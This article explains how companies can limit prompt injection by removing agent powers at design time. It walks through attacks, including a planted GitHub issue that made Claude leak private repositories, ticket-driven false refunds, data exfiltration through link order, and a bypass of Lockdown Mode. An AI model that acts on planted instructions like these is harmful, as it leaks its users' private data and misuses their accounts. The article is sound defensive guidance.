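# Restricting AI agents' powers at design time to limit prompt injection in companies

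## Prompt injection and the three agent powers that make it dangerous

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a language model reads makes it do something its user or operator did not ask for. The text can be in an email, a web page, a job application or a bug report. When models could only write answers, a successful attack usually produced a bad answer. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, customer records, payment systems and code, so the same attack can send out private files or move money. Nobody has found a way to make models ignore every such text. Much of the defence therefore depends on the people who decide what a model may read and do.

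### Agents, tools and connections

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or issuing a refund. To call one, the model writes a request that names the tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then chooses its next call, which is the choice an attacker wants to steer, and the loop continues until the task is done.

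A model's context is all the text it is reading at a given moment, whoever wrote it. It includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the steps so far and every tool result. A session is one run of the agent with one continuous context. Each new session starts with a fresh context, so a malicious instruction from the morning's session cannot affect the afternoon's unless the agent saved it somewhere it will read again.

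Few companies write all their agents' tools themselves. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 with ready-made connections for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Each connection runs through a "server", a program that offers a set of tools, and one agent application can use many servers at once. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

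Under the Model Context Protocol's design rules, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the application that runs the agent collects the results from all the servers and passes them to the model, so a stranger's comment from a public forum can end up in the same context as a payroll record.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is reading

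Developers try to mark the source of each part of the context with role tags, which label it as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. In the published rules for its models, OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level, and it trains the models to prioritize conflicting instructions by that level. Under such a scheme, the model should treat text tagged as tool output as information, never as instructions.

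Role tags affect how models represent the source of a text less than the way the text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in four models. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the trace that a tag leaves. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool-output tag. The classifiers still assigned a probability of 76 to 88% to user text and at most 20% to tool output.

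The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, varying the framing around a fixed command. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most. Stating that the user had written the command could push it towards the top of that range. The four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers left larger models to future work, so these percentages should not be assumed to hold for the strongest systems.

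In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the attacker's text to the database in a form that it can never interpret as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models offer no place for such a fix, which helps to explain why prompt injection has lasted. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training can make a model much less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it does not separate instructions from data.

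Successful prompt injections have become less likely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least, and broke every model at least once. Anthropic's later Opus 5 did better. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate in a more general test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can email a company for free can make more than 15 attempts.

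### Direct and indirect injection

The attacker in a direct injection is the person typing to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where an agent will later read it while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed that the user prompts the model, and they demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat.

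In an example from David C, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never notice. The text doesn't have to be hidden, though. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people through deception. In one attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025, the planted text was written to look like a routine email about a staff restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests.

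Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the model's maker, so developers who confuse the two will leave the problem to the maker. But indirect injection harms the company that deployed the agent, or its customers. A customer-service agent faces both direct and indirect injection, because the customer in the chat window is also an outsider.

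### The three powers

How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent is able to do. Three powers matter most:

- **Untrusted input**: the agent reads content that an outsider could have written or altered.
- **Sensitive access**: the agent can read private data or reach important systems.
- **Outward action**: the agent can change something, or send information outside.

Willison (2025) made the best-known argument about their combination in a June blog post, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Models follow instructions in the content they read, so an outsider who can get text into the context can give the agent instructions. If the agent can read private data, the outsider can tell it to fetch some, and if it can also communicate externally, the outsider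 can tell it where to send the data, a step called exfiltration. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to take, the outsider has no way to give it instructions, or the data has no way out.

Willison's claim that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent looks too strong for the best models of 2026, given the contest results. The rest of the argument does not depend on how often attacks succeed, because it concerns what a successful attack can reach.

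A company can easily give an agent all three powers by accident. A single mailbox tool can supply them, because strangers can write to the mailbox, it holds private messages, and the agent can send replies. Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request as a channel to the outside, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click, because the web address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site.

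Willison's version covers only the theft of data, but an agent can also do harm without disclosing anything, for example by deleting records or paying a false refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which allows an unsupervised session at most two of the three powers, therefore defines the third more broadly, as the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering anything that persists, such as a file, an order or an account balance. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition and agreed that the trifecta had left this gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested for harm of this kind. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments in which CAISI staff planted instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address, and the agent often complied.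 Running such a program could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

### The GitHub case of May 2025

GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can file an "issue" on a public repository to report a bug or ask for a change, and anyone can read its "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and code and open pull requests on behalf of an account's owner.

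*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates an attack on a user through the GitHub MCP server. The researchers used repositories they had prepared, so no real victim lost data. The account held a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects. The researchers connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. Acting as an outsider, they filed an issue on the public repository that contained instructions for any agent reading it. They then asked the agent, as the account's owner would, to look at the open issues.

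The agent fetched the issues and found the planted text. It then read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request listed the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary. Engineers call the point where an attacker's text enters the system a "source", and the tool or channel that does the harm a "sink". Here the public issue was the source, the public pull request was the sink, and the private repositories supplied the leaked data.

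None of the tools malfunctioned. The server returned issues and opened a pull request when the agent asked it to, and it returned private files to an account entitled to read them. The German technology site heise online, in *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, also stressed that the attack used no bug in the server and that the agent could reach the private data because it was using the user's own account. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Invariant Labs sells tools for securing agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

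GitHub later gave users ways to remove some of the powers. In December 2025 it announced an optional "lockdown mode" (GitHub, 2025), which reduces untrusted input by making several reading tools withhold text written on public repositories by people without permission to change the code. Users can also run the server in read-only mode, which stops the agent from opening a pull request. A third measure, on by default, strips out invisible characters and other concealed text, but it would have done little here because the planted issue was written in ordinary visible prose.

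### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is called a confused deputy, after the programmer Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the notes. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the customer had no right to do, and the company lost its billing records.

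A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, Tymshare, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. An agent on GitHub is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's text while holding its owner's permissions. It is more vulnerable in one respect, because the stranger can write a whole plan into an issue, while Tymshare's customer could supply only a file name.

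Hardy's remedy was to have each party hand over the permission along with the name of the file, so that the compiler can write only where that party is allowed to write. David C accepts that programmers can repair ordinary confused deputies in ways like this, but calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, a designer should assume that the model will sometimes be confused and judge an agent by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

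### Why the decision belongs at design time

Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the permission to write in the directory. Agents go wrong in the same way. A team may release an agent that reads public bug reports and has no access to private data, then connect it to the company's internal files a month later. The new access makes the agent dangerous, even though the code that reads the bug reports has not changed.

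Before release, a team can list the agent's tools and permissions and remove some of them, but it cannot anticipate everything an attacker might write, and the attacker can keep changing the text after the agent is running. The team may also be the only party that can see all the agent's tools and permissions together. Willison found that vendors usually fixed reported attacks on their own products promptly, mostly by closing the channel through which the data left, but a vendor cannot do this for a set of tools that a customer has assembled from several suppliers.

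An agent's list of tools tends to grow unless someone limits it, because tools come in bundles. Before a December 2025 update to GitHub's server, a team that wanted only its tools for reading files and reading pull requests had to load 27 tools.

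## How to map an agent's powers before it ships

A company can approve each of an agent's tools and still release a dangerous agent. According to Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, access reviews confirm that each tool has a legitimate purpose but rarely check whether outside text could make the agent link several tools into an attack. Snyk sells software that looks for such links, but a team can map a small agent in a spreadsheet. The map shows who can write the text the agent reads, which of the three powers each tool supplies, and which routes an attacker's text could take through the tools.

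A support agent that answers customers' tickets for an online shop might have six tools, which let it read a ticket, search the shop's help articles, look up a customer's record, load a web page, send a reply and issue a refund. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes an attack on a similar agent. A customer's ticket contains an instruction to collect the logs from every data warehouse the agent can reach and upload them to the attacker's web address, supposedly to investigate a fault.

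### Step 1: List what the agent can use

For each agent, the team writes down:

- the account it runs under and the credentials it holds
- every tool it can call, including any built into the application that runs it
- every data source those tools can read
- any memory it keeps between sessions
- any sub-agents, meaning other agents to which it can hand part of a task

The credentials matter more than the tools' descriptions because they set the limit of what an attacker can reach. In the GitHub case of May 2025, the agent could open private repositories because it used its owner's account. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that a server's token (the credential it presents to other systems) should give access only to what its tools need. The map should record everything the token gives access to today, even if no current tool uses all of it.

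Agents from the same supplier can run under different identities. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists the identities used in the company's coding products. Agents in the chat window or a programmer's editor act as the human user, while automated flows combine the identities of a service account and a human user.

The team should get the list of tools directly from the servers, using the credentials the agent will use in production. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) currently allows a server to show different tools to callers with different permissions, and to change its list over time. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool named "search". Every entry on the map should therefore name both the server and the tool.

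Some channels are not on any server's list. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. An agent that can run any command is equally dangerous whether the tool for doing so came from a server or with the application. The agent's display is also a channel, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* treats any links it shows to unapproved sites as public channels.

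A sub-agent goes on the map as a tool, with all its powers. If it reads web pages and returns a summary, the summary counts as untrusted text.

### Step 2: Ask who can write to each source

For each source the agent will read, the team asks who could have written or altered its contents. Errico and colleagues note that an attacker with no access to the agent can plant text in support tickets, emails, calendar events, issue trackers, pull requests and shared documents. Most of these sit inside a company's own systems, so a source isn't trustworthy just because it is internal.

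An agent can sometimes read more than its users realise. According to GitLab, a chat agent on a GitLab installation shared by many organisations can read public projects outside the user's own group. An employee who thinks of the agent as working on company code may not expect it to read a stranger's comment.

In an optional feature built with Microsoft, GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but it would mislabel a private issue into which an employee had pasted a customer's email. The team therefore has to ask who wrote the text as well as who owns the system, and should treat the text as untrusted if nobody can say who wrote it.

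Anyone with an email address can write a ticket for the support agent, and whoever runs a website controls its pages. The shop's staff write the help articles. The shop's systems fill in the customer records, except for names and addresses, which customers enter through forms that accept only short, checked values. If customers could also type delivery notes into their records, the records would be an untrusted source.

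### Step 3: Label each tool

The team then labels each tool with the powers it gives the agent. One tool may need several labels, as a mailbox tool does. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, a list of the problems the company's scanner reports, allows several labels per tool. A tool for running code on an employee's laptop would usually need all three labels.

The labels should reflect what a tool makes possible, whatever its purpose. The support agent has `fetch_url` so it can read pages, but the model chooses the web address, which can carry data out.

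| Tool | What it does | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outward action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Opens the ticket the agent is working on | Yes | | |
| `search_kb` | Searches public help articles written by staff | | | |
| `read_customer_record` | Opens any customer's contact details, orders and payments | | Yes | |
| `fetch_url` | Loads any web page | Yes | | Yes |
| `send_reply` | Emails a message to an address the model supplies | | | Yes |
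| `issue_refund` | Refunds an order the model names | | | Yes |

Tickets contain personal details, but `read_ticket` has no sensitive label because it opens only the current ticket, and the person who wrote that ticket already knows what is in it. A tool that searched everyone's tickets would need the label.

A tool that reads both public and private data, such as GitHub's file-reading tool, is harder to label. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a Brown University thesis, Ntousakis (2026) proposes two solutions. The tool can return a label with each result, or the developer can split the tool in two, for example into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. Before release, splitting is the more useful option because each tool then has one fixed label. A team that can do neither should assume that every call returns private data.

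Ntousakis's scheme gives each tool two ratings, high or low, for the confidentiality of what it reads and of the places it writes to. This is quick to fill in, but as Ntousakis acknowledges, it cannot distinguish between kinds of private data, and people who label by hand may be inconsistent. Writing a short reason beside each label makes inconsistencies easier to find.

All three powers are common among published servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) applied similar labels to MCP servers and found 121 with at least one tool that brings in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that has network access. A team that connects several servers can give its agent all three powers without meaning to.

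### Step 4: List the routes

An agent picks its own sequence of tool calls, so Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a reviewer must consider every possible combination of its tools. Six tools have 64 combinations, counting the empty one, and the 27 tools that GitHub's server used to load together have more than 134 million.

The labels make the job much smaller. Every route through private data joins one untrusted source, one sensitive store and one sink, so the number of routes is:

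routes = sources × sensitive stores × sinks

The support agent has two sources (`read_ticket` and `fetch_url`), one sensitive store (`read_customer_record`) and three sinks (`fetch_url`, `send_reply` and `issue_refund`). That makes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 routes:

1. `read_ticket` → `read_customer_record` → `fetch_url`: a ticket tells the agent to look up another customer and load a web address that contains the details.
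2. `read_ticket` → `read_customer_record` → `send_reply`: a ticket tells the agent to email another customer's record to the attacker.
3. `read_ticket` → `read_customer_record` → `issue_refund`: a ticket tells the agent to find every order its author has ever placed and refund them all.
4. `fetch_url` → `read_customer_record` → `fetch_url`: a web page tells the agent to load a second page, with a customer's details in the address.
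5. `fetch_url` → `read_customer_record` → `send_reply`: a web page supplies an email address and tells the agent to send a record there.
6. `fetch_url` → `read_customer_record` → `issue_refund`: a web page names a customer and tells the agent to refund that person's orders.

An attack can involve many more than three calls, but if it uses private data it will contain one of these routes. The agent may read the private data before it reads the attacker's text. For example, it may open a customer's record as part of its normal work and then load a malicious page when the record is already in the context. A reviewer therefore shouldn't dismiss a route because the agent usually makes those calls in a different order.

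The count shows where the routes overlap. `fetch_url` appears in four of the six routes, so a team would examine closely whether the agent needs it. But the count does not measure risk. A route that anyone can start by sending an email may matter more than several that begin on an obscure website. The team should also consider how much data one call can return, and whether the company can undo what the sink does.

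### Step 5: List the harm that needs no private data

An attacker places an order with a shop, then writes in a ticket that order 4417 arrived broken and that the shop's policy requires an immediate refund without further checks. The agent reads the ticket and pays the refund. It doesn't open a customer record, because the attacker already knew the order number.

This attack needs only two tools, `read_ticket` and `issue_refund`. Invariant Labs lists this type of attack as a "destructive" flow, which requires only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, for example by sending money. It lists the lethal trifecta separately, as a "data leak" flow.

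The team counts these paths by multiplying the number of sources by the number of damaging tools. The support agent has two sources and one tool that pays out money, so it has two paths. A cautious team would add two more for `send_reply`, because nobody can recall a sent email, and a message from the shop's address could send other customers to a fraudulent site.

Counting them separately matters when the team starts removing powers. Removing `read_customer_record` would eliminate all six routes in the previous step, but an attacker could still get a refund by asking for one in a ticket. A check for the lethal trifecta alone would then pass the agent.

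### Step 6: Follow untrusted text into storage

Suppose the shop sets up a nightly job that copies resolved tickets into the knowledge base so that its agent can learn from past cases. An attacker can now file a ticket with instructions planted in it. Even if the agent ignores the instructions, or an employee closes the ticket by hand, the job copies the text. Weeks later, another customer asks a similar question, `search_kb` returns the old ticket, and the agent reads the attacker's instructions in a session where it is also allowed to open the new customer's record.

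The knowledge base is now a third source, which raises the number of routes from six to nine (3 × 1 × 3) and the number of paths to an improper refund from two to three. The code, name and description of `search_kb` have not changed.

Rewriting untrusted text before storing it doesn't make it safe. In the labelling system Microsoft describes, anything derived from an untrusted input stays untrusted. By that rule, a model's summary of a ticket needs the same label as the ticket, and so does a note the agent saves to its memory after reading the ticket.

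The team lists every place that the agent, its tools, scheduled jobs or staff copy untrusted text to, then checks whether any agent reads from those places. Each place an agent reads from becomes a new source of untrusted text, and the team repeats the search from there until it finds no new sources.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs and Snyk introduced a partly automated version of this audit, called toxic flow analysis, in July 2025. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) explains that the software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. It records how far to trust each tool's output, how sensitive the tool's data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would break security.

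The method has a static half and a run-time half. The static half uses the agent's configuration, tools and MCP servers, all of which a team has before release. The run-time half uses data the company collects while monitoring the agent in production. Before release, the software can only estimate whether a general file-reading tool will open public or private files, while a record of real calls shows which ones it opened. But that record covers only what the agent has already done, so it comes too late to influence the design.

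Run-time tracking requires identifying which calls belong to the same context. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made this harder by removing the opening handshake and the session identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The gateway Ntousakis designed, a program that all tool calls pass through, starts a new session each time a client connects. Under the new version, the client or gateway has to track sessions by other means.

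Snyk's current scanner, Agent Scan, does much of the inventory automatically. It searches a computer's configuration files for agents and servers, then connects to the servers to fetch their tool descriptions. Snyk has said it uses AI classifiers to label tools as destructive, sensitive or public. But the classifiers would need more than a tool's description to detect that a nightly job copies tickets into the knowledge base.

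Using the scanner carries some risk. It has to run the code of the servers installed on the machine to read their tool descriptions, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in an isolated environment. The scanner also sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk.

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, described toxic flow analysis in November 2025 as being in its early stages. By April 2026, its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) called the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but kept it at "Assess", a rating for techniques worth exploring but not yet ready to recommend widely. In separate guidance, Thoughtworks recommends using it in regular threat-modelling sessions led by people, because discussion can reveal undocumented behaviour. A support manager might mention the nightly copying job, for example.

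### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

The labels on the map would be easier to keep up to date if the servers supplied them. MCP allows this to a limited extent. A server can attach optional "annotations" to each tool, including four hints about its behaviour:

| Hint | What it covers | What a client assumes if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It may make changes |
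| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change could destroy something | It could |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It may not be |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | It does |

The assumptions for missing hints are cautious, but the Model Context Protocol project admits that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the assumptions. A malicious server could also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the protocol's rules require clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts.

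Even if developers set the hints honestly, the hints would not reproduce the support agent's map. No hint covers private data, so `read_customer_record` would look much like `search_kb`. `openWorldHint` covers both reading from outside and sending to it, so it doesn't show which of the two a tool does. Its meaning also depends on which systems a company counts as internal. A developer could reasonably decide that the shop's ticket system is internal and mark `read_ticket` as closed to the outside world, although strangers write the tickets.

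A developer could correctly mark `fetch_url` as read-only, because loading a page changes nothing. The MCP project says a client might, for example, use that hint to skip the confirmation prompt. An agent could then load a web address containing a customer's details without asking anyone. Microsoft suggests a better rule, which lets a read-only tool that reaches outside run freely only when everything passed to it is public. But Microsoft would also let read-only tools that stay inside run unconditionally, including the support agent's `search_kb` after the tickets had been copied in.

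Developers have proposed richer labels, and the most relevant proposal, from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitivity. It was still a draft in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to consider it alongside related ideas. The July version of the protocol added no new risk labels. The project plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027, and its maintainers will hold back any proposal that isn't ready by then. WebMCP, a separate interface for browsers, already has a hint for output that may contain untrusted content, as Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* shows.

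Companies that want better labels now can put their own in `_meta`, a field that MCP provides for extra information. GitHub's optional labels use this field, and Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. But an ordinary client ignores labels it doesn't recognise, so the company also has to control the client or gateway.

Until the standard improves, the team should keep its own labels and use a trusted supplier's hints only as a first draft. The team can already enforce the simplest part of the map, the list of tools each agent may call. Since July, requests sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, and the Model Context Protocol project notes that a gateway can use that name to decide which calls to allow.

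### One table for the whole company

A company with many agents needs a table with one row per agent. GitLab publishes a similar comparison for its own products, showing which of the three powers agents have in each of three environments. Its remote flows can write only within one group of projects and run in a sandbox that blocks external communication. GitLab concludes that these and other limits break the trifecta. Its agents in chat and in programmers' editors have all three powers unless the customer restricts their tools. GitLab assumes throughout that an agent has every available tool, which is a sensible starting point for any company because someone may switch on the remaining tools later.

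A shop's table might look like this, with the agents that combine the most powers at the top:

| Agent | Owner | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outward action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Head of support | Tickets, web pages | Customer records | Web requests, emails, refunds |
| CV screener | Head of recruitment | CVs | Applicants' files | None |
| Press monitor | Head of communications | News sites | None | Posts to the staff wiki |
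| Payroll assistant | Payroll manager | None | Salaries | Emails |
| Handbook search | HR manager | None | None | None |

Agents with two powers should be grouped by which two they have. The press monitor can act on a stranger's instructions but has no private data to leak. The payroll assistant has private data and a way to send it, but strangers apparently have no way to reach it, so adding a single untrusted source would give it all three powers.

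That source may already exist elsewhere in the table. If the payroll assistant answers questions by searching the staff wiki, it reads what the press monitor posts there, including any instructions a news site has planted. The payroll assistant then belongs in the top group with the support agent. The full table should also record which shared stores each agent reads and writes, to catch such links.

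Finding all the agents is harder than filling in their rows, because employees can connect tools without asking an engineer. Errico and colleagues give the example of a product manager who links one agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer-support system for everyday work. Agent Scan can run in the background, checking employees' machines regularly and reporting to a central account. It won't find agents that run in a supplier's cloud. To find those, the company can search its records of which outside applications have access to its accounts.

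Each row should have a named owner with the authority to remove a tool, and nobody should add one without the owner's agreement. The owner also needs to know when a supplier changes the tools. MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, and Invariant Labs' scanner warns when a tool's description has changed since an earlier scan. Either event is a reason to relabel the affected tools and recount the routes.

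## The view that no agent session should hold all three powers

When a map shows that an agent has all three powers, the most direct response is to remove one. Supporters of this view want every unsupervised session to lack at least one of untrusted input, sensitive access and outward action, however well the model resists attacks. Willison and Meta have made the best-known arguments for this view.

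### Why a filter is not enough

Several companies sell "guardrails", filters that read incoming text and block whatever looks like an injection. Willison distrusts vendors who advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, and in later posts called even 99% a failing grade. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

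Real attackers can do better because they learn from their failures. Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers revised each attack in response to the defence it faced, and these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. People competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

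If an agent has no means of sending data out, an attacker cannot give it one by rewording a malicious email, however many times they try. Ordinary code blocks the call even if the email causes the model to attempt it.

The argument becomes somewhat weaker as models improve, because removing a power limits what an agent can do for the company even if attacks almost never succeed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that all 720 injection attempts in an outside evaluation had failed against three of its models in its coding tool. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any check could catch a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal step in running a project's tests, and he still preferred agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

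### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published the Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, partly inspired by a similarly named policy for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta holds that an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- **[B]** it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data"
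- **[C]** it can "change state or communicate externally"

An agent that needs all three powers in a single session should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this:

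- **[BC], without untrusted input:** the bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context.
- **[AC], without sensitive access:** the bot works without sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment, so an attacker gains nothing that matters.
- **[AB], without outward action:** the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or can send a message only after a person has checked it.

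Only the [AC] version removes a power completely. The [BC] bot still reads mail from other people and the [AB] bot still sends it. In practice, Meta treats a power as removed once the company has narrowed it enough, so the protection depends on how well the company chooses whom to trust. Meta's other examples also rely on narrowing:

| Agent | Powers it keeps | How Meta limits the third |
|---|---|---|
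| Public travel assistant | [A] and [B] | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed |
| Web research assistant | [A] and [C] | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved session data, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's prompt |
| Internal coding agent | [B] and [C] | The company filters everything the agent reads by who wrote it, and people review material that the filter blocked by mistake |

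A team can easily restrict the wrong tool. The support agent has to read tickets, so its team might limit `send_reply` to the address on the ticket, but an attacker who wrote the ticket would still receive the stolen record. It would be better to limit `read_customer_record` to the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, once the shop has verified who that is. An attacker could still use a malicious web page to steal that one record through `fetch_url`, so the team would also need to remove or restrict that tool.

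### Switching powers within a session

An agent may need different pairs of powers at different stages of a task. Meta allows it to begin in [AC], browsing the internet without access to anything private, and then make a one-way switch to internal systems, at which point the software disables its external communication. For example, an agent could research a supplier online, then compare its findings with the company's contracts.

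The order matters because what the agent has read stays in its context, even after it closes the browser or the contracts. Software can withdraw outward action halfway through a session, but the effects of untrusted input and sensitive access last until the session ends. If the agent regained its connection after reading the contracts, instructions from a malicious page it had read earlier could make it send their terms out. Starting with the contracts and then browsing the live web would be just as dangerous.

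Meta's example mentions only disabling communication, but its definition of [C] also includes changing state. The switch should therefore disable writing too, because otherwise instructions on the page could make the agent delete the contracts. It should also block writing to the agent's own memory, since a later session that can communicate might read what was written there.

### Which power to remove

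Willison argues that outward channels are by far the easiest of the three powers to restrict without making a system much less useful. Companies usually deploy an agent to read material that often includes both private data and outsiders' text. Many agents can do most of their work without contacting arbitrary websites.

Companies also have existing controls for each power. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) matches the three powers to controls in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Tool authorisation determines what content the agent can read, access roles and the storage of passwords and keys determine which sensitive systems it can reach, and network rules determine where it can connect. The paper recommends refusing outbound connections by default, which also covers tools that the team forgot to map. However, this does not prevent misuse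 of an approved service. The support agent could still email a record through the shop's own mail system or pay a false refund.

A restricted channel can also carry more information than its designers expect. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared as links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this by building a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Paul told Claude to find the user's profile by following the letters of the user's name. Claude opened only permitted links, but the order of its visits spelled out the name. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found on pages it had opened. Meta's travel assistant relies on a similar restriction, so its designers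 would need to check whether an outsider can influence the list of permitted addresses.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a commercial product built around removing outward channels. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for enterprise, education and healthcare plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI designed the optional mode for a small group with unusual security needs, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

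The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what it blocks or limits:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached web content, so opening a page sends no live request to the site's owner.
- Deep research and agent mode, which carry out longer tasks, are unavailable.
- ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web or download files for data analysis.
- Users cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

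Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from reaching the model, so one in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat.

In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust, and not to let ChatGPT write even to those unless they are confident that an attacker could not see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but it can supply data for an attacker to steal. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will prevent every leak.

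Willison approved of the design because its restrictions do not depend on an AI system's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined thief. Even a deliberate attempt to remove a power can be incomplete. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers used HTML pop-ups to bypass Lockdown Mode and reach a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had to patch the flaw.

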